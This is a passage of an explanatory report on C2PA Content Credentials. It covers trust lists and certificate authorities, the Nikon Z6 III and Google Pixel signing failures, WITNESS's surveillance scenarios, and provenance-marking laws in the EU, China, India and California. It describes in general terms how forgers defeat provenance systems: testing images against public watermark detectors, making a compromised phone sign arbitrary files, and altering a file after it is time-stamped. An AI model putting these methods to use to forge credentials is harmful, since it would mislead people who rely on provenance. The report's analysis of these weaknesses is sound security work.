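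Certificate authorities set their own prices, and SSL.com offers one free Level 1 certificate, valid for a year, with 10,000 time-stamps. Cost may therefore matter less than paperwork. A group of volunteers that cannot register without alerting a hostile government would probably fail SSL.com's checks and have to use someone else's app.

The steering committee governs the programme, and a task force administers it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* names employees of Arm and Google among the task force's co-chairs and reports that Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the highest level. A rival phone maker has to submit details of its security design to a programme that a Google employee helps to run. Google's early qualification is not evidence of favouritism, since the company had the necessary money and hardware.

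### Who is on the lists

C2PA publishes the trust list, the list of conforming products and a separate list for time-stamping. Anyone can browse them online in the Conformance Explorer. SSL.com qualified as an authority in September 2025, and in November DigiCert (2025) described itself as one of the first on the list. In March 2026 Wondrasek named only those two, both American, as confirmed and said the list was still filling up. Tauth Labs, which sells authentication to financial companies and local governments, announced later that year that it had joined.

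These announcements are not a full count, but they suggest the list began with far fewer authorities than the dozens each browser maker accepts. If C2PA had to remove DigiCert, which also bought Symantec's web certificate business, many products might have to switch to a few remaining authorities at the same time.

Perry and Scouten show a layout in which an authority's entry gives the company's name and the certificate's serial number, fingerprint and dates, but has no field for the country. Anyone who wants to know which governments could put pressure on the listed authorities has to look up each company.

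The time-stamping list works like the main one. It contains authorities that issue certificates to time-stamping services, and a checking program uses it to decide whose dates to accept. DigiCert offers both signing certificates and time-stamps. This is convenient for customers, but a government that could coerce such a company might obtain both a certificate for an impostor and a false date for the impostor's pictures. This would be harder if the checking program required the time-stamp to come from a different company from the one that issued the certificate.

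C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. It no longer adds certificates, and those already listed work until they expire. C2PA promises that anything signed with one of these certificates before it expired will "always be considered valid against the legacy trust model". But its *FAQs* say that makers of checking programs need not use the interim list. A photograph signed in 2023 can therefore pass in one program and fail in another, even if nobody has changed the file.

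The transition was awkward for new signers too. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, C2PA's own Verify site still relied on the interim list after the freeze, so a newly approved product could appear there as unknown unless its certificate was also on that list.

### The coalition's case

C2PA argues that signatures are of little use without a trust list, and the false Leica record supports this argument. The coalition also points out that trust lists have existed for decades. Browsers have their own, Adobe keeps one for signed documents, and the European Union keeps another. Any organisation that runs a certificate authority can join the C2PA list if it meets the coalition's published policy.

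In its *FAQs*, C2PA stresses how little it controls. Using Content Credentials is optional. The standard is open, developers can use it without joining the coalition, and members have agreed not to charge for patents they contributed. Others can keep their own trust lists, as the news-standards body IPTC does for publishers.

C2PA also says it judges signers, not the truth of what they sign. This protects individual pictures from censorship, but C2PA can still refuse or remove an app, which would affect every picture the app signs afterwards.

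The argument from openness is weaker. Our company in Nairobi can build its app from the free standard without asking anyone, but its pictures will not count as Trusted by default until C2PA approves the app and a listed authority gives it a certificate. Readers notice that status, and getting it requires a contract with C2PA.

### The harms C2PA foresaw

Before the official trust list existed, C2PA set out many of the objections to Content Credentials in its harms modelling, an attempt to predict how people might misuse the system. In the December 2021 version, C2PA warned that a government could use credentials to enforce laws on journalists' identities, which could lead to "suppression of speech". It pointed to "fake news" laws that governments were already using against dissent.

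C2PA also expected some people to be left out. Accreditation already favours professionals over community reporters and other witnesses, and content credentials could increase that disparity. Audiences and platforms might distrust the work of small publishers that could not produce credentials. C2PA also foresaw that people might have no way to contest a misleading result, even if it damaged their reputation.

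In 2021 C2PA answered these concerns by pointing out that participation was optional and that people could sign anonymously or under a pseudonym and remove sensitive details from a record. Anyone without a certificate could make one, and C2PA did not require checkers to use any particular trust list. It proposed lobbying for better laws to counter abusive ones.

Version 2.0 undermined the two replies that most helped small publishers. People could still make their own certificates, but pictures signed with them would not be trusted by default. C2PA conceded in its harms modelling for that version that the change "may add barriers to smaller organizations or individuals". It now promises to work with developers and others to provide suitable tools. This is a weaker safeguard because small publishers must now wait for someone else to provide a tool, whereas they could make a certificate without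 help.

In C2PA's defence, self-made certificates had let small publishers take part but had never earned them much trust, because readers could not tell an honest certificate from a forgery. The official list made this disadvantage more visible and probably harder to overcome.

The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, made a related criticism in September 2025 in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. Kate Kaye studied the specifications and developers' discussions for the report and interviewed people who had worked with the system. She found that missing credentials can count against a picture, that a company's product could override C2PA's privacy guidance, and that some people who had used or evaluated the system thought its goals had expanded. The study did not examine the conformance programme, so its findings concern C2PA's design more than its treatment of applicants.

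C2PA's harms modelling states that a picture without credentials may still be trustworthy and that its creator may have good reasons for not using the system. This is sound advice for readers, but platforms often make the judgment for them when they choose how to label and rank pictures.

### A human-rights group inside the coalition

WITNESS, which helps people use video to document human-rights abuses, has taken part in C2PA since 2021. It co-chairs the task force on threats and harms and led the harms modelling, which now covers 38 possible harms. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) describes what WITNESS gained and the limits of its influence.

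WITNESS got involved early enough to help write C2PA's guiding principles, which include protecting privacy and considering users around the world. When a later technical proposal threatened one of these principles, WITNESS staff could cite an agreed rule instead of arguing the case from the beginning. WITNESS also held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok.

Much of the human-rights advice went into guidance that companies are free to ignore. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory thought it was too early to tell whether C2PA would give the harms enough weight against commercial pressure. They also cautioned that other groups could not easily repeat their experience, since WITNESS had years of expertise and joined while the rules were still open to change.

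WITNESS now wants an independent body to examine products that follow C2PA's technical rules but cause harm. It would be separate from C2PA, the certificate authorities and the product makers. It would have a public charter and members from different regions, and people could appeal its decisions. It could recommend that a certificate authority revoke a product's certificate.

This would give people outside the industry a way to complain, which they badly need, but it would also add grounds for revocation. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory would let the body consider products that are unlawful, but an app that hides a photographer's identity may be unlawful in the country where she most needs it. The body would need to judge a law against human-rights standards before helping to enforce it. Otherwise governments could use the body to remove the tools that WITNESS wants to protect.

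### The Nikon Z6 III failure

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Photographers requested certificates through Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, and loaded them onto their cameras. Eight days later Nikon confirmed a fault that Adam Horshack had found. The camera could sign a picture it had not taken, which he demonstrated with an AI-made image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

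Horshack got the Nikon camera to put a genuine signature on a false record without breaking any cryptography. C2PA's *FAQs* is therefore wrong when it says that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards. An attacker can also exploit a mistake in an approved signer's product.

Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) published the company's first notice on 5 September. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces a later email in which Nikon told registered customers that it was also halting new certificates. Nikon itself decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

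PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained that after the service was suspended, a camera with a certificate could continue signing until its owner connected it to Nikon Imaging Cloud, which then deleted the certificate. A forger could keep the certificate by staying offline. Common checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they continued to accept the signatures.

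Honest photographers were worse off because they lost their proof of provenance, as DigiNotar's honest customers had lost their certificates. According to Wondrasek, Nikon told them that their credentials "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". A time-stamp could not separate a genuine picture from a forged one, because both could carry equally good signatures from the same week.

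The damage was limited because the service had run for only about a week. The same fault in a camera that had been signing for five years could have discredited a whole archive. Nikon acted quickly, as Horshack said. Withdrawing trust took days, but the September notices gave no date for restoring it. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported that a lasting fix would probably need new camera software and that Nikon had given no timetable.

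The incident also showed that Nikon has power over individual customers. It issues certificates through registered accounts and can delete a certificate when the camera connects. Nikon did this to contain a security fault, but a government could press a manufacturer to delete one photographer's certificate.

### Signed records, watermarks and fingerprints

In early 2026, Microsoft published a broader study of these weaknesses, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), which compared signed records, hidden watermarks and fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code based on how a picture looks, which a program can match against a database even after small changes to the file. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and the study's co-author Andrew Jenks was C2PA's first chair, so the study's doubts are more striking than its support for the standard.

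Young and colleagues looked for "high-confidence" results, in which a checker can, under defined conditions, verify with certainty a record's claims about a picture's origin and changes. They found that a signed record can achieve this if the product creates it in a secure environment. They also recommend adding a watermark so that a checker can recover the record if a platform strips it. Fingerprints cannot give such certainty and are expensive at scale, but they can help a human investigator.

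If anyone can use a watermark detector, an attacker can alter a picture repeatedly and test it until the watermark disappears or a false one passes. Young and colleagues therefore recommend extra protection, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. A private detector is safer from this attack, but outsiders then have to trust the company's account of what the detector found.

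The study also describes "reversal" attacks, which make real pictures look artificial or artificial ones look real. For example, someone could use AI to change a patch of sky in a genuine photograph of a beating. The editing program correctly records that AI altered the picture, but if an app reduces this record to the label "AI", viewers may dismiss the beating as invented. Young and colleagues suggest showing where in the picture the edit was made, which would help viewers see that only the sky had changed.

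Cameras are a harder problem. C2PA advertises in its *FAQs* that a camera can sign pictures without an internet connection. Young and colleagues find that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results, because its owner may be able to tamper with the signing process. They want manufacturers to put that process in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware. Version 2.3 of the standard lets certificates show how secure the device is.

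Young and colleagues also recommend that developers of public checking tools consider displaying only high-confidence results, and that companies make weaker evidence available to forensic investigators. This would spare readers a confusing mixture of signals, but it could hide accurate records from older or cheaper cameras, making those pictures look the same as unsigned ones. The researchers recognise that people may wrongly discredit genuine media that lacks provenance, and they call for more research on how to display results.

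If apps follow this advice, decisions about what hardware qualifies for C2PA's assurance Level 2 will also influence which photographs the public sees with a credential.

### Appeals, governments and public logs

C2PA's early charter provides for written appeals of steering committee decisions and does not exclude anyone from making one. The appeal goes to the chair, who considers it with the same committee and must reply within a reasonable time. According to ToIP, the conformance agreements add mediation and other ways to resolve disputes. Applicants sign an agreement before the assessment, so they should have some remedy if C2PA rejects their product.

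A photographer has no such agreement with C2PA. If C2PA removes the app she uses, she depends on the developer to object. C2PA's charter provides no outside judge like the Lord Chancellor under Henry VIII's law of 1534. The charter does specify Delaware law and courts, which may help a large company but are of little use to a small developer in Nairobi.

Under C2PA's published description of who can join the trust list, any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets the requirements can qualify. The description does not exclude governments, so an interior ministry that could pass the security checks could apply. Mozilla refused a similar request from Kazakhstan. C2PA's harms modelling covers abuse by states, but the main remedy it lists is lobbying for better laws, which would not help a committee decide whether to accept a ministry's application.

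A ban on state-run authorities would have drawbacks too. A public broadcaster or an election office might have good reasons to run one, and a government can secretly control a private company. A rule about conduct would probably work better than one about ownership. It could require every authority to disclose government orders where the law allows, and C2PA could remove from the trust list any authority that issued false certificates.

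C2PA would first need to find the false certificates. Its public lists cover authorities and products, but not the individual certificates that authorities issue. Its descriptions of the programme mention no equivalent of Certificate Transparency, the public logs that exposed Symantec. If an authority gave a police force a certificate in the name of a news agency's app, the agency might not learn of it until a suspicious picture appeared.

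Copying the web's logs would create a privacy risk, because website addresses are public but a photographer may want to hide that she owns a signing camera. A government could use a log with an entry for every camera to count the cameras or link pictures to them. C2PA could expose fewer people by logging only the certificates of companies' online services, but a false certificate for a camera would then go unrecorded.

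## Laws that require provenance marks, 2025 to 2026

The C2PA standard is voluntary, but governments have begun to require provenance marks. China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025, India's on 20 February 2026 and the European Union's on 2 August 2026. California's legislature set the same date for its first requirements. All four began with AI-made content, so that people can recognise it. Their rules differ on who must add a mark, who can read it and what happens to a file without one.

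### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them, and to give people a way to detect the marks. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes, as well as any AI-written text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

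Providers whose systems were already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

An ordinary photograph needs no mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also exempt routine editing, such as minor cropping, and private individuals who post deepfakes as a hobby. The company that provides the hobbyist's tool must still mark its output. Platforms that only carry other people's content have no duties under Article 50, so they can strip marks without breaking this law, although the Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve them. The largest platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services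 Act to reduce risks such as election disinformation, and the Commission expects the marks to help them do so.

Under Article 50, marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but companies can choose the technique. In June 2026, six independent experts supplied more detail in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). They ask companies that sign the code to put two marks on most files: digitally signed metadata that records whether AI made or changed the content, and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) needs neither.

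Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that does not sign has to show regulators that its own measures are good enough, and Paul, Weiss expect it to face closer scrutiny.

Bontcheva and her colleagues do not name C2PA. But IPTC (2026), which keeps its own list of news publishers for the C2PA system, concludes that no other technology meets their criteria for signed metadata. The code also does not specify whose certificates are acceptable. An AI company could comply using a certificate from outside C2PA's trust list, but verification software might then not show its records as Trusted. The EU may therefore be steering most AI companies toward C2PA's list without giving any European body a say in who is on it. In the dispute over website certificates,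 the EU had insisted that its national supervisors have that say.

If the public might see a company's output, the company must let the public use its detector for free. But it may restrict detectors for text watermarks, which are often misread, to "verified expert" users, such as regulators, police, fact-checkers, researchers and the media. The company must decide who qualifies, and a newspaper will probably find it easier to prove that it does than a freelance reporter will.

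Users can also download a signed copy of a detector's result, with a hash of the file and the time of the check. Each AI company thus becomes something like a notary for its own products. It can attest that its system made a picture, but a negative result means only that the detector did not find that company's marks.

### Four ways to connect the detectors

A fact-checker who receives a picture that has lost its metadata has to upload it to one company's website after another to look for a watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues give signatories until 2 February 2027 to make these checks easier by adopting at least one of four solutions.

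If companies accept queries in a standard format, the fact-checker would use a single checking service, which would pass the picture to the relevant companies' detectors and collect their answers. Each company would still judge its own watermark, but the service's owner could see which pictures people doubted and could leave out a small company's detector. If most people used the same service, its owner would have both the panopticon and the chokepoint that Nottingham describes.

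Alternatively, a company can put a mark in the picture that anyone's software can read and that shows which detector to use. The fact-checker's computer could then contact only that detector, so no intermediary would need to see her query. This would centralize less than a common checking service, but somebody would have to maintain the directory that links marks to detectors. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the second draft of the code made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for images, audio and video, but the final version made it one option among several.

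Several companies can also form a consortium and run one shared detector. This option would be the most convenient for the fact-checker and the most centralized. The consortium would receive every query, report every result and set the technical terms for joining. A fault in the detector could produce wrong results for all members' content at once. The code limits this power by requiring the consortium to admit any signatory, including small companies, and to make its detector work with other detectors.

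Finally, a company can propose another way to connect signatories' detectors that works comparably well. What this would centralize depends on the proposal. National regulators would have to judge whether it was good enough, and they don't yet have recognised benchmarks for doing so.

The European Commission treats company-run detectors as temporary and wants companies to move to a standard detector that works for every provider's marks and can run on a person's own device. No company would then see who checked what, and whoever wrote the standard would have more influence. But the attacks on public detectors that Young and colleagues described give companies a genuine security reason to keep detectors on their own servers, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company is doing so for security or to keep control.

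### China's labels and platform checks

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025. AI services must put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead people, such as imitation voices and realistic scenes. They must also add metadata that identifies the content as AI-made, gives the service provider's name or code, and includes a reference number. A compulsory national standard sets the format.

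The Chinese standard leaves space for a company's own security code but does not require a digital signature, so it needs no certificate authorities or trust list. Anyone with suitable software can read the metadata, and a forger can change it, though the measures forbid changing it.

Platforms have to examine what people upload. If the metadata identifies a video as AI-made, the platform labels it as AI-made. If only the uploader declares that it is AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If neither does but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the video as suspected AI-made. The platform also adds its own name or code to the metadata.

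Unmarked content thus remains legal, but a platform's detector can cast doubt on it. A detector could mistakenly label a genuine video of a factory fire "suspected", and the measures give the uploader no right of appeal. Officials would not need to remove an embarrassing video if a platform had already told viewers it was probably fake.

The metadata names the company, not the user, but the company may be able to link the reference number to an account, and Chinese law requires real-name registration for most online accounts. A user can ask an AI service for content without a visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

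The government has more direct control over the AI services. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling before they offer it. These requirements resemble the English rules on who could own a press more than the rules on which books people could print.

### India's identifiers and three-hour takedowns

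India's rules apply to realistic synthetic audio, images and video. WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) welcomes some changes from the October 2025 draft. The ministry exempted text and routine editing, and it dropped a requirement that a visible label cover 10 percent of the content.

Online services that let people create or share synthetic content must still label it and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata with a unique identifier. The identifier points to the company's computer system, but the rules do not require a record of how someone made the content. WITNESS calls this "platform traceability". If a human-rights group uses AI to add subtitles to genuine footage, the footage could carry a platform's identifier but no record that the group used AI only for the subtitles.

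The ministry did not set a common format or require digital signatures, so each company can invent its own system and may be the only one able to read the result. The rules forbid anyone to remove the metadata. WITNESS points out that a user whose metadata reveals her identity would have no lawful way to delete it, and that the rules do not stop the government from making a company match identifiers to accounts.

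In India, large social media companies must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and then verify the answer, for instance with automated detectors. A company that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through can lose its protection from liability for what users post, which gives it a reason to treat doubtful content as synthetic. Tech Policy Press' *India bets on AI detection* describes how such doubt harmed protesters in Tehran when critics used AI detection results to discredit a genuine photograph of their protest that somebody had edited. A signed record of the edit could have shown which parts of the photograph were original.

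The rules also require services to use automated tools to stop users from creating or sharing synthetic content that breaks any Indian law. WITNESS objects that this covers far more than recognisable child-abuse images, for which reliable filters exist. Software cannot reliably decide whether a satirical video is defamatory. The rules do not require the service to tell a user why it blocked a video or to consider a challenge.

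Platforms in India now have three hours, down from 36, to obey a government or court order to remove unlawful content, whether or not it was made with AI. The limit for intimate images is two hours, which is easier to defend because every view adds to the harm. The home ministry also runs a portal called Sahyog, through which many agencies and state governments can send takedown notices. According to Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026), the portal operates with little transparency and few safeguards.

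A platform in India that receives an order against a protest video has three hours to respond, which leaves little time to find out whether the video is genuine. The platform risks much more by keeping the video up than by removing it. The power to issue such orders does not depend on provenance marks, so even the best possible standard for them would not remove it.

A platform may tell a victim, or someone acting for the victim, the identity of a user who broke the synthetic-media rules. A woman shown in a fake nude picture has good reason to want the name of the person who circulated it. But a politician could claim that an authentic recording was a deepfake and ask who posted it. Disclosure must follow other applicable law, but the rules do not require the platform to warn the user first. WITNESS wants a court to decide whether the user's identity should be disclosed.

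### California's rules for AI companies, platforms and cameras

California's legislature passed SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, in 2024 and extended it in 2025 through AB 853. AI companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure with the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detector. The detector must not reveal provenance data that could identify a particular user. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

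From January 2027, large social media sites, search engines and similar platforms must check files for provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. They must tell users when this data reliably shows that AI made a file or a camera captured it, and let users inspect the data. They may not knowingly remove the data where keeping it is technically feasible. WITNESS lobbied for the reference to established standards, which avoids naming a particular technology. C2PA is the most likely to benefit, since most platforms have few other standards to choose from.

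From 2028, the law will also cover authentic content. Makers of new cameras, phones and other recording devices sold in California must give users the option, switched on by default, of including a hidden record with the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time of capture. Photographers do not have to identify themselves, and the law sets no penalty for publishing an unsigned picture.

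This would help the photojournalist whose newspaper loses her camera's record whenever it posts a picture on social media. It would also make unsigned pictures more conspicuous. Once most new phones add records and most platforms keep them, viewers may start asking why a picture has none.

### WITNESS on surveillance

In July 2026 WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which Jacobo Castellanos Rivadeneira led. WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) lists its three pathways to harm: regulatory misuse, architectural capture and implementation failures.

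A government might deliberately misuse regulation by requiring a creator's name in every credential or connecting credentials to a national identity system. But WITNESS thinks the more likely near-term danger is a well-meaning regulator who makes C2PA credentials compulsory without understanding how others could use them. Architectural capture seems to mean that somebody gains control of the servers, databases or identity services that the credentials depend on. An implementation failure can start with one badly chosen default setting.

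WITNESS illustrates these dangers with seven fictional scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes one about a documentary filmmaker who enters her name when she installs editing software. Months later, she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press-freedom group. The software has attached her name to the clip because she never found the setting to prevent this.

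In other scenarios, a government uses an anti-disinformation law to track down a reporter, a local newsroom's secret partnership with a foreign outlet is exposed, and a video maker loses his anonymity. Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights* describes a scenario in which someone is denied a job for verifying content the government disliked. Server logs of verification checks could make this possible.

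The most technical scenario concerns a human-rights organisation that removes names and locations from its footage of war crimes but signs videos with its own name in places where its staff are safer. It signs both sets of videos with the same uncommon software, which leaves its own signature in each record. An intelligence agency searches a public index of credentials and finds that signature both beside the organisation's name and on the anonymous footage. So few people in the region use the software that the match identifies the organisation, and making the name optional would not have prevented this.

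These scenarios show what could happen but don't measure how often it does. About thirty experts reviewed them, and every scenario relies on ordinary features of the system rather than an unlikely technical breakthrough. They are therefore useful warnings for the software's designers, even if none has happened in exactly this form.

WITNESS also proposes red lines and wants companies and governments to adopt safeguards before people come to harm. At the launch, its associate director Mahsa Alimardani said that "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure." WITNESS's recommendations for India suggest where it would draw some of these lines. It recommends that credentials contain no personal details by default, and that nobody reveal a user's identity without a court's permission and a warning to the user.

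### A register of journalists

WITNESS describes one kind of law that could control journalists without any change to C2PA's standard. Imagine that a government sets up a national press authority and requires journalists to register with it before their work can carry a verified credential. A reporter in the capital would go through these steps:

1. She proves her identity to the authority, which gives her a registration number and a certificate.
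2. Her camera app adds the number to every picture's record. An app that always includes such optional details still follows the standard.
3. The app signs the record, so she cannot delete the number without breaking the signature.
4. Checking programs in her country accept the authority's certificates in addition to those on C2PA's list, as the standard allows.
5. After she reports on a minister's property deals, the authority revokes her certificate, and her later pictures appear without a verified author.

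According to the passage that Techdirt quotes, such a law "would require no modification to the specifications whatsoever". The software also could not distinguish this use from a legitimate one. A journalists' union that verified its members would produce the same kind of record, except that the verification would be voluntary rather than required by law.

C2PA could remove the camera app from its list, but that would not help the reporter if the government told local checking programs to accept the app anyway. A ban on identity details would not be a good solution either, because some photographers want credit for their work and some newspapers want readers to know who vouches for a picture.

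The reporter could still publish without a credential. But if the government also made platforms refuse uncredentialed work, the reporter would have to register in order to publish.

### The regulators' reply

European regulators have a good answer to the charge that they are licensing speech, because Article 50 applies to synthetic content and does not require photographers or writers to seek approval for authentic work. The European Commission says the marks focus on how content was made, "not on who created the content". Companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose, do not need to keep a full history of the file, and may choose their own marking technique.

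The Commission adds that a mark should not affect whether content is judged illegal. An AI label does not make a lawful cartoon unlawful or excuse an illegal image. Seventeenth-century English licensers, by contrast, examined the content itself.

This reply answers the claim that the EU requires creators to identify themselves, but it is a weaker answer to WITNESS's concern about what happens once the infrastructure exists. Companies that adopt C2PA to satisfy European law will probably use the same software elsewhere, including in countries with weaker privacy protections. The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of Article 50.

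If IPTC is right that only C2PA fits the code's description of signed metadata, companies have less choice of technology in practice than the code appears to give them. But they can prove that a different technique works equally well, or decline to sign the code. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no agreed tests exist yet for comparing techniques. For now, a company with an unusual technique would have to persuade regulators with its own test results, which a small firm may find harder than adopting C2PA.

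WITNESS supports transparency rules and contributed to the code. It disagrees with European regulators mainly about whether safeguards should be introduced with the marks or after problems appear.

### How close the laws come to licensing

English press licensing worked when printers could not lawfully opt out, presses were scarce, almost every London book passed through one register, and officers could punish a missing licence without proving that the book was harmful.

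The EU meets two of these conditions for AI companies and none for ordinary publishers. An AI company cannot opt out of marking, and a regulator can fine it for unmarked output even if nobody was deceived. But the regulator would have to show that the company's system made the content, since an unmarked photograph is lawful. The tools are not scarce either. Article 50 also covers open-source AI systems, but people can run copies on their own computers and remove the marking code. The EU has no single register, though C2PA's trust list could become similar to one if nearly all AI companies used it.

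China's system comes closest to English press licensing. AI services and platforms cannot opt out of labelling, and people who post AI-made content must declare it. The government controls which services can operate and blocks many foreign ones, much as England once limited printing presses and inspected imported books. It does not run a single register of individual files, since each company numbers its own output. People can still lawfully post an unmarked photograph, and the labelling rules do not require them to get approval first. China has other laws for censoring content, so it has little need to turn the labels into licences.

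In India, platforms must label synthetic content and can lose legal protection if they knowingly fail to. Nobody keeps a common register of marks, and the tools are widely available. The government exercises most of its power after publication, through takedown orders. Its position resembles that of the English government after press licensing ended in 1695, but enforcement is much faster. The duty to filter synthetic content before publication is closer to licensing, except that a private company makes the decision instead of a bishop, usually with software. The author may never learn the reason for the decision.

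California's law is the least coercive, but it may put in place more of what a licensing system needs than the others do. A few companies make most phones and cameras, and from 2028 their new devices will have to add provenance records by default. Large platforms will already be checking for those records, probably through C2PA's standard and trust list. The system would still lack a penalty for publishing a picture without a record, which the First Amendment would make very hard to defend in an American court. A government with fewer constitutional limits could adopt the same devices and standard and add the penalty.

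## Phone makers as signers of photographs, 2025 to 2026

California's rule for recording devices takes effect in 2028 and will apply mainly to phones. Google and Apple, which write the operating systems for most of the world's smartphones, acted sooner. Google built Content Credentials into the Pixel 10 in 2025, and Apple followed in September 2026 with Apple Reference Image, which it designed outside the C2PA system. Each company both makes the phone and decides whether it is trustworthy enough to sign photographs.

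### How a Pixel signs a picture

The Pixel 10's camera app attaches a Content Credential to every JPEG photograph it takes, as Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain. To meet the requirements of Assurance Level 2, C2PA's highest current rating, the phone has to prove its security to Google, which runs its own C2PA certificate authority:

1. From the moment the phone starts, its hardware builds a chain of evidence about the software it is running.
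2. A separate security chip creates a new pair of keys for the camera app and keeps the secret key inside.
3. The phone sends Google the public key and the evidence. Google's servers check that the phone is genuine, that it started an approved version of Android, how recent its security updates are and which app asked for the key.
4. If the checks succeed, Google issues a certificate, and the chip uses the key to sign one picture.

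Each key signs only one picture. If a phone reused its keys, someone could compare the records and link a photographer's anonymous picture to one posted under their name. Google also issues certificates without requiring a user account, and Lynch and Hanna say that its certificate authority does not log IP addresses. Photographers cannot check this themselves, so they have to trust Google.

The Pixel 10 can also time-stamp pictures. It keeps a clock in protected hardware, where the user cannot change it, and sets it regularly while the phone is online. If the phone then loses its signal, it can still date pictures as long as it stays switched on. This is useful in remote places, but a viewer has to trust the phone for the date as well as the picture.

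Google therefore holds most of the power over a Pixel photograph's provenance. It makes the phone, approves the software, issues the certificate and has a seat on C2PA's steering committee. It also shows people the provenance information in Google Photos and, since September 2026, in Google Messages (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). Other developers may use the same Android tools for their own camera apps, but they depend on Google's judgment of which phones can be trusted.

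### Buchanan's forged Pixel photographs

Lynch and Hanna acknowledged that the system's security depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and therefore on up-to-date security patches. In August 2026 the security researcher Buchanan showed that this condition could fail. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) included an AI-generated picture that the Verify site identified as an unedited photograph from the Pixel camera app. Buchanan also posted a video that YouTube labelled "captured with a camera", although no camera had captured it.

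Buchanan used flaws that give an attacker full control of a phone without changing anything that Google's servers check. He did not break the cryptography or extract a key from the security chip. Google still issues certificates to the phone as usual, and the attacker can make the chip sign any file he chooses. Yet Google refuses certificates to a phone whose owner has openly unlocked it to install other software. A journalist who replaces Android with a system she considers safer may therefore lose the ability to sign.

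Buchanan reported the problems at least 90 days before he wrote about them. Google can patch the software flaws, although public attack tools worked on fully updated Pixels when he wrote. Other flaws are in the hardware of phones people already own, and he thinks nobody can realistically fix most of those.

Buchanan describes only one response from Google. The label disappeared from his YouTube video within hours, presumably because somebody at Google removed it by hand. He replaced the video with another. Removing labels one at a time works only when Google hears about each forgery, and few forgers will publicise their work as he did.

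The Pixel system's signatures still stop casual forgery, because most people who post fakes will never attack a phone. But a signature matters most when the stakes are high. Buchanan points out that governments and companies that break into phones collect unpublished flaws, and these are the groups he would least like to see forging credentials. A valid credential would make their fakes more convincing than they would be without the system. One compromised phone could also sign pictures for many people.

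Google's privacy design makes it harder to revoke all the forgeries from such an attack. Because each certificate covers one picture, Google could revoke a known forgery's certificate without harming honest photographers, which Nikon could not do with its Z6 III. But single-use keys hide which pictures came from the same phone, so finding one forgery does not lead investigators to the others. Unless Google keeps some record it has not described, it would have to leave the other forgeries' certificates valid or revoke those of genuine photographs too.

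Trusted time-stamps also had a weakness. In October, Buchanan (2026) published a picture of a lottery ticket with the winning EuroMillions numbers for 28 August in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*. The picture had a valid time-stamp from hours before the draw. The time-stamping service had worked correctly. But C2PA lets signers leave parts of a file out of the hash, because some file formats require it, so a dishonest signer can alter a picture after obtaining the time-stamp.

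None of the checking tools Buchanan could find reported anything unusual about the lottery ticket. Neal Krawetz had publicly listed the underlying weakness in June 2025. Buchanan wants C2PA to specify which parts of each format a signer may leave out, and to require checking tools to enforce those limits.

### Apple Reference Image, step by step

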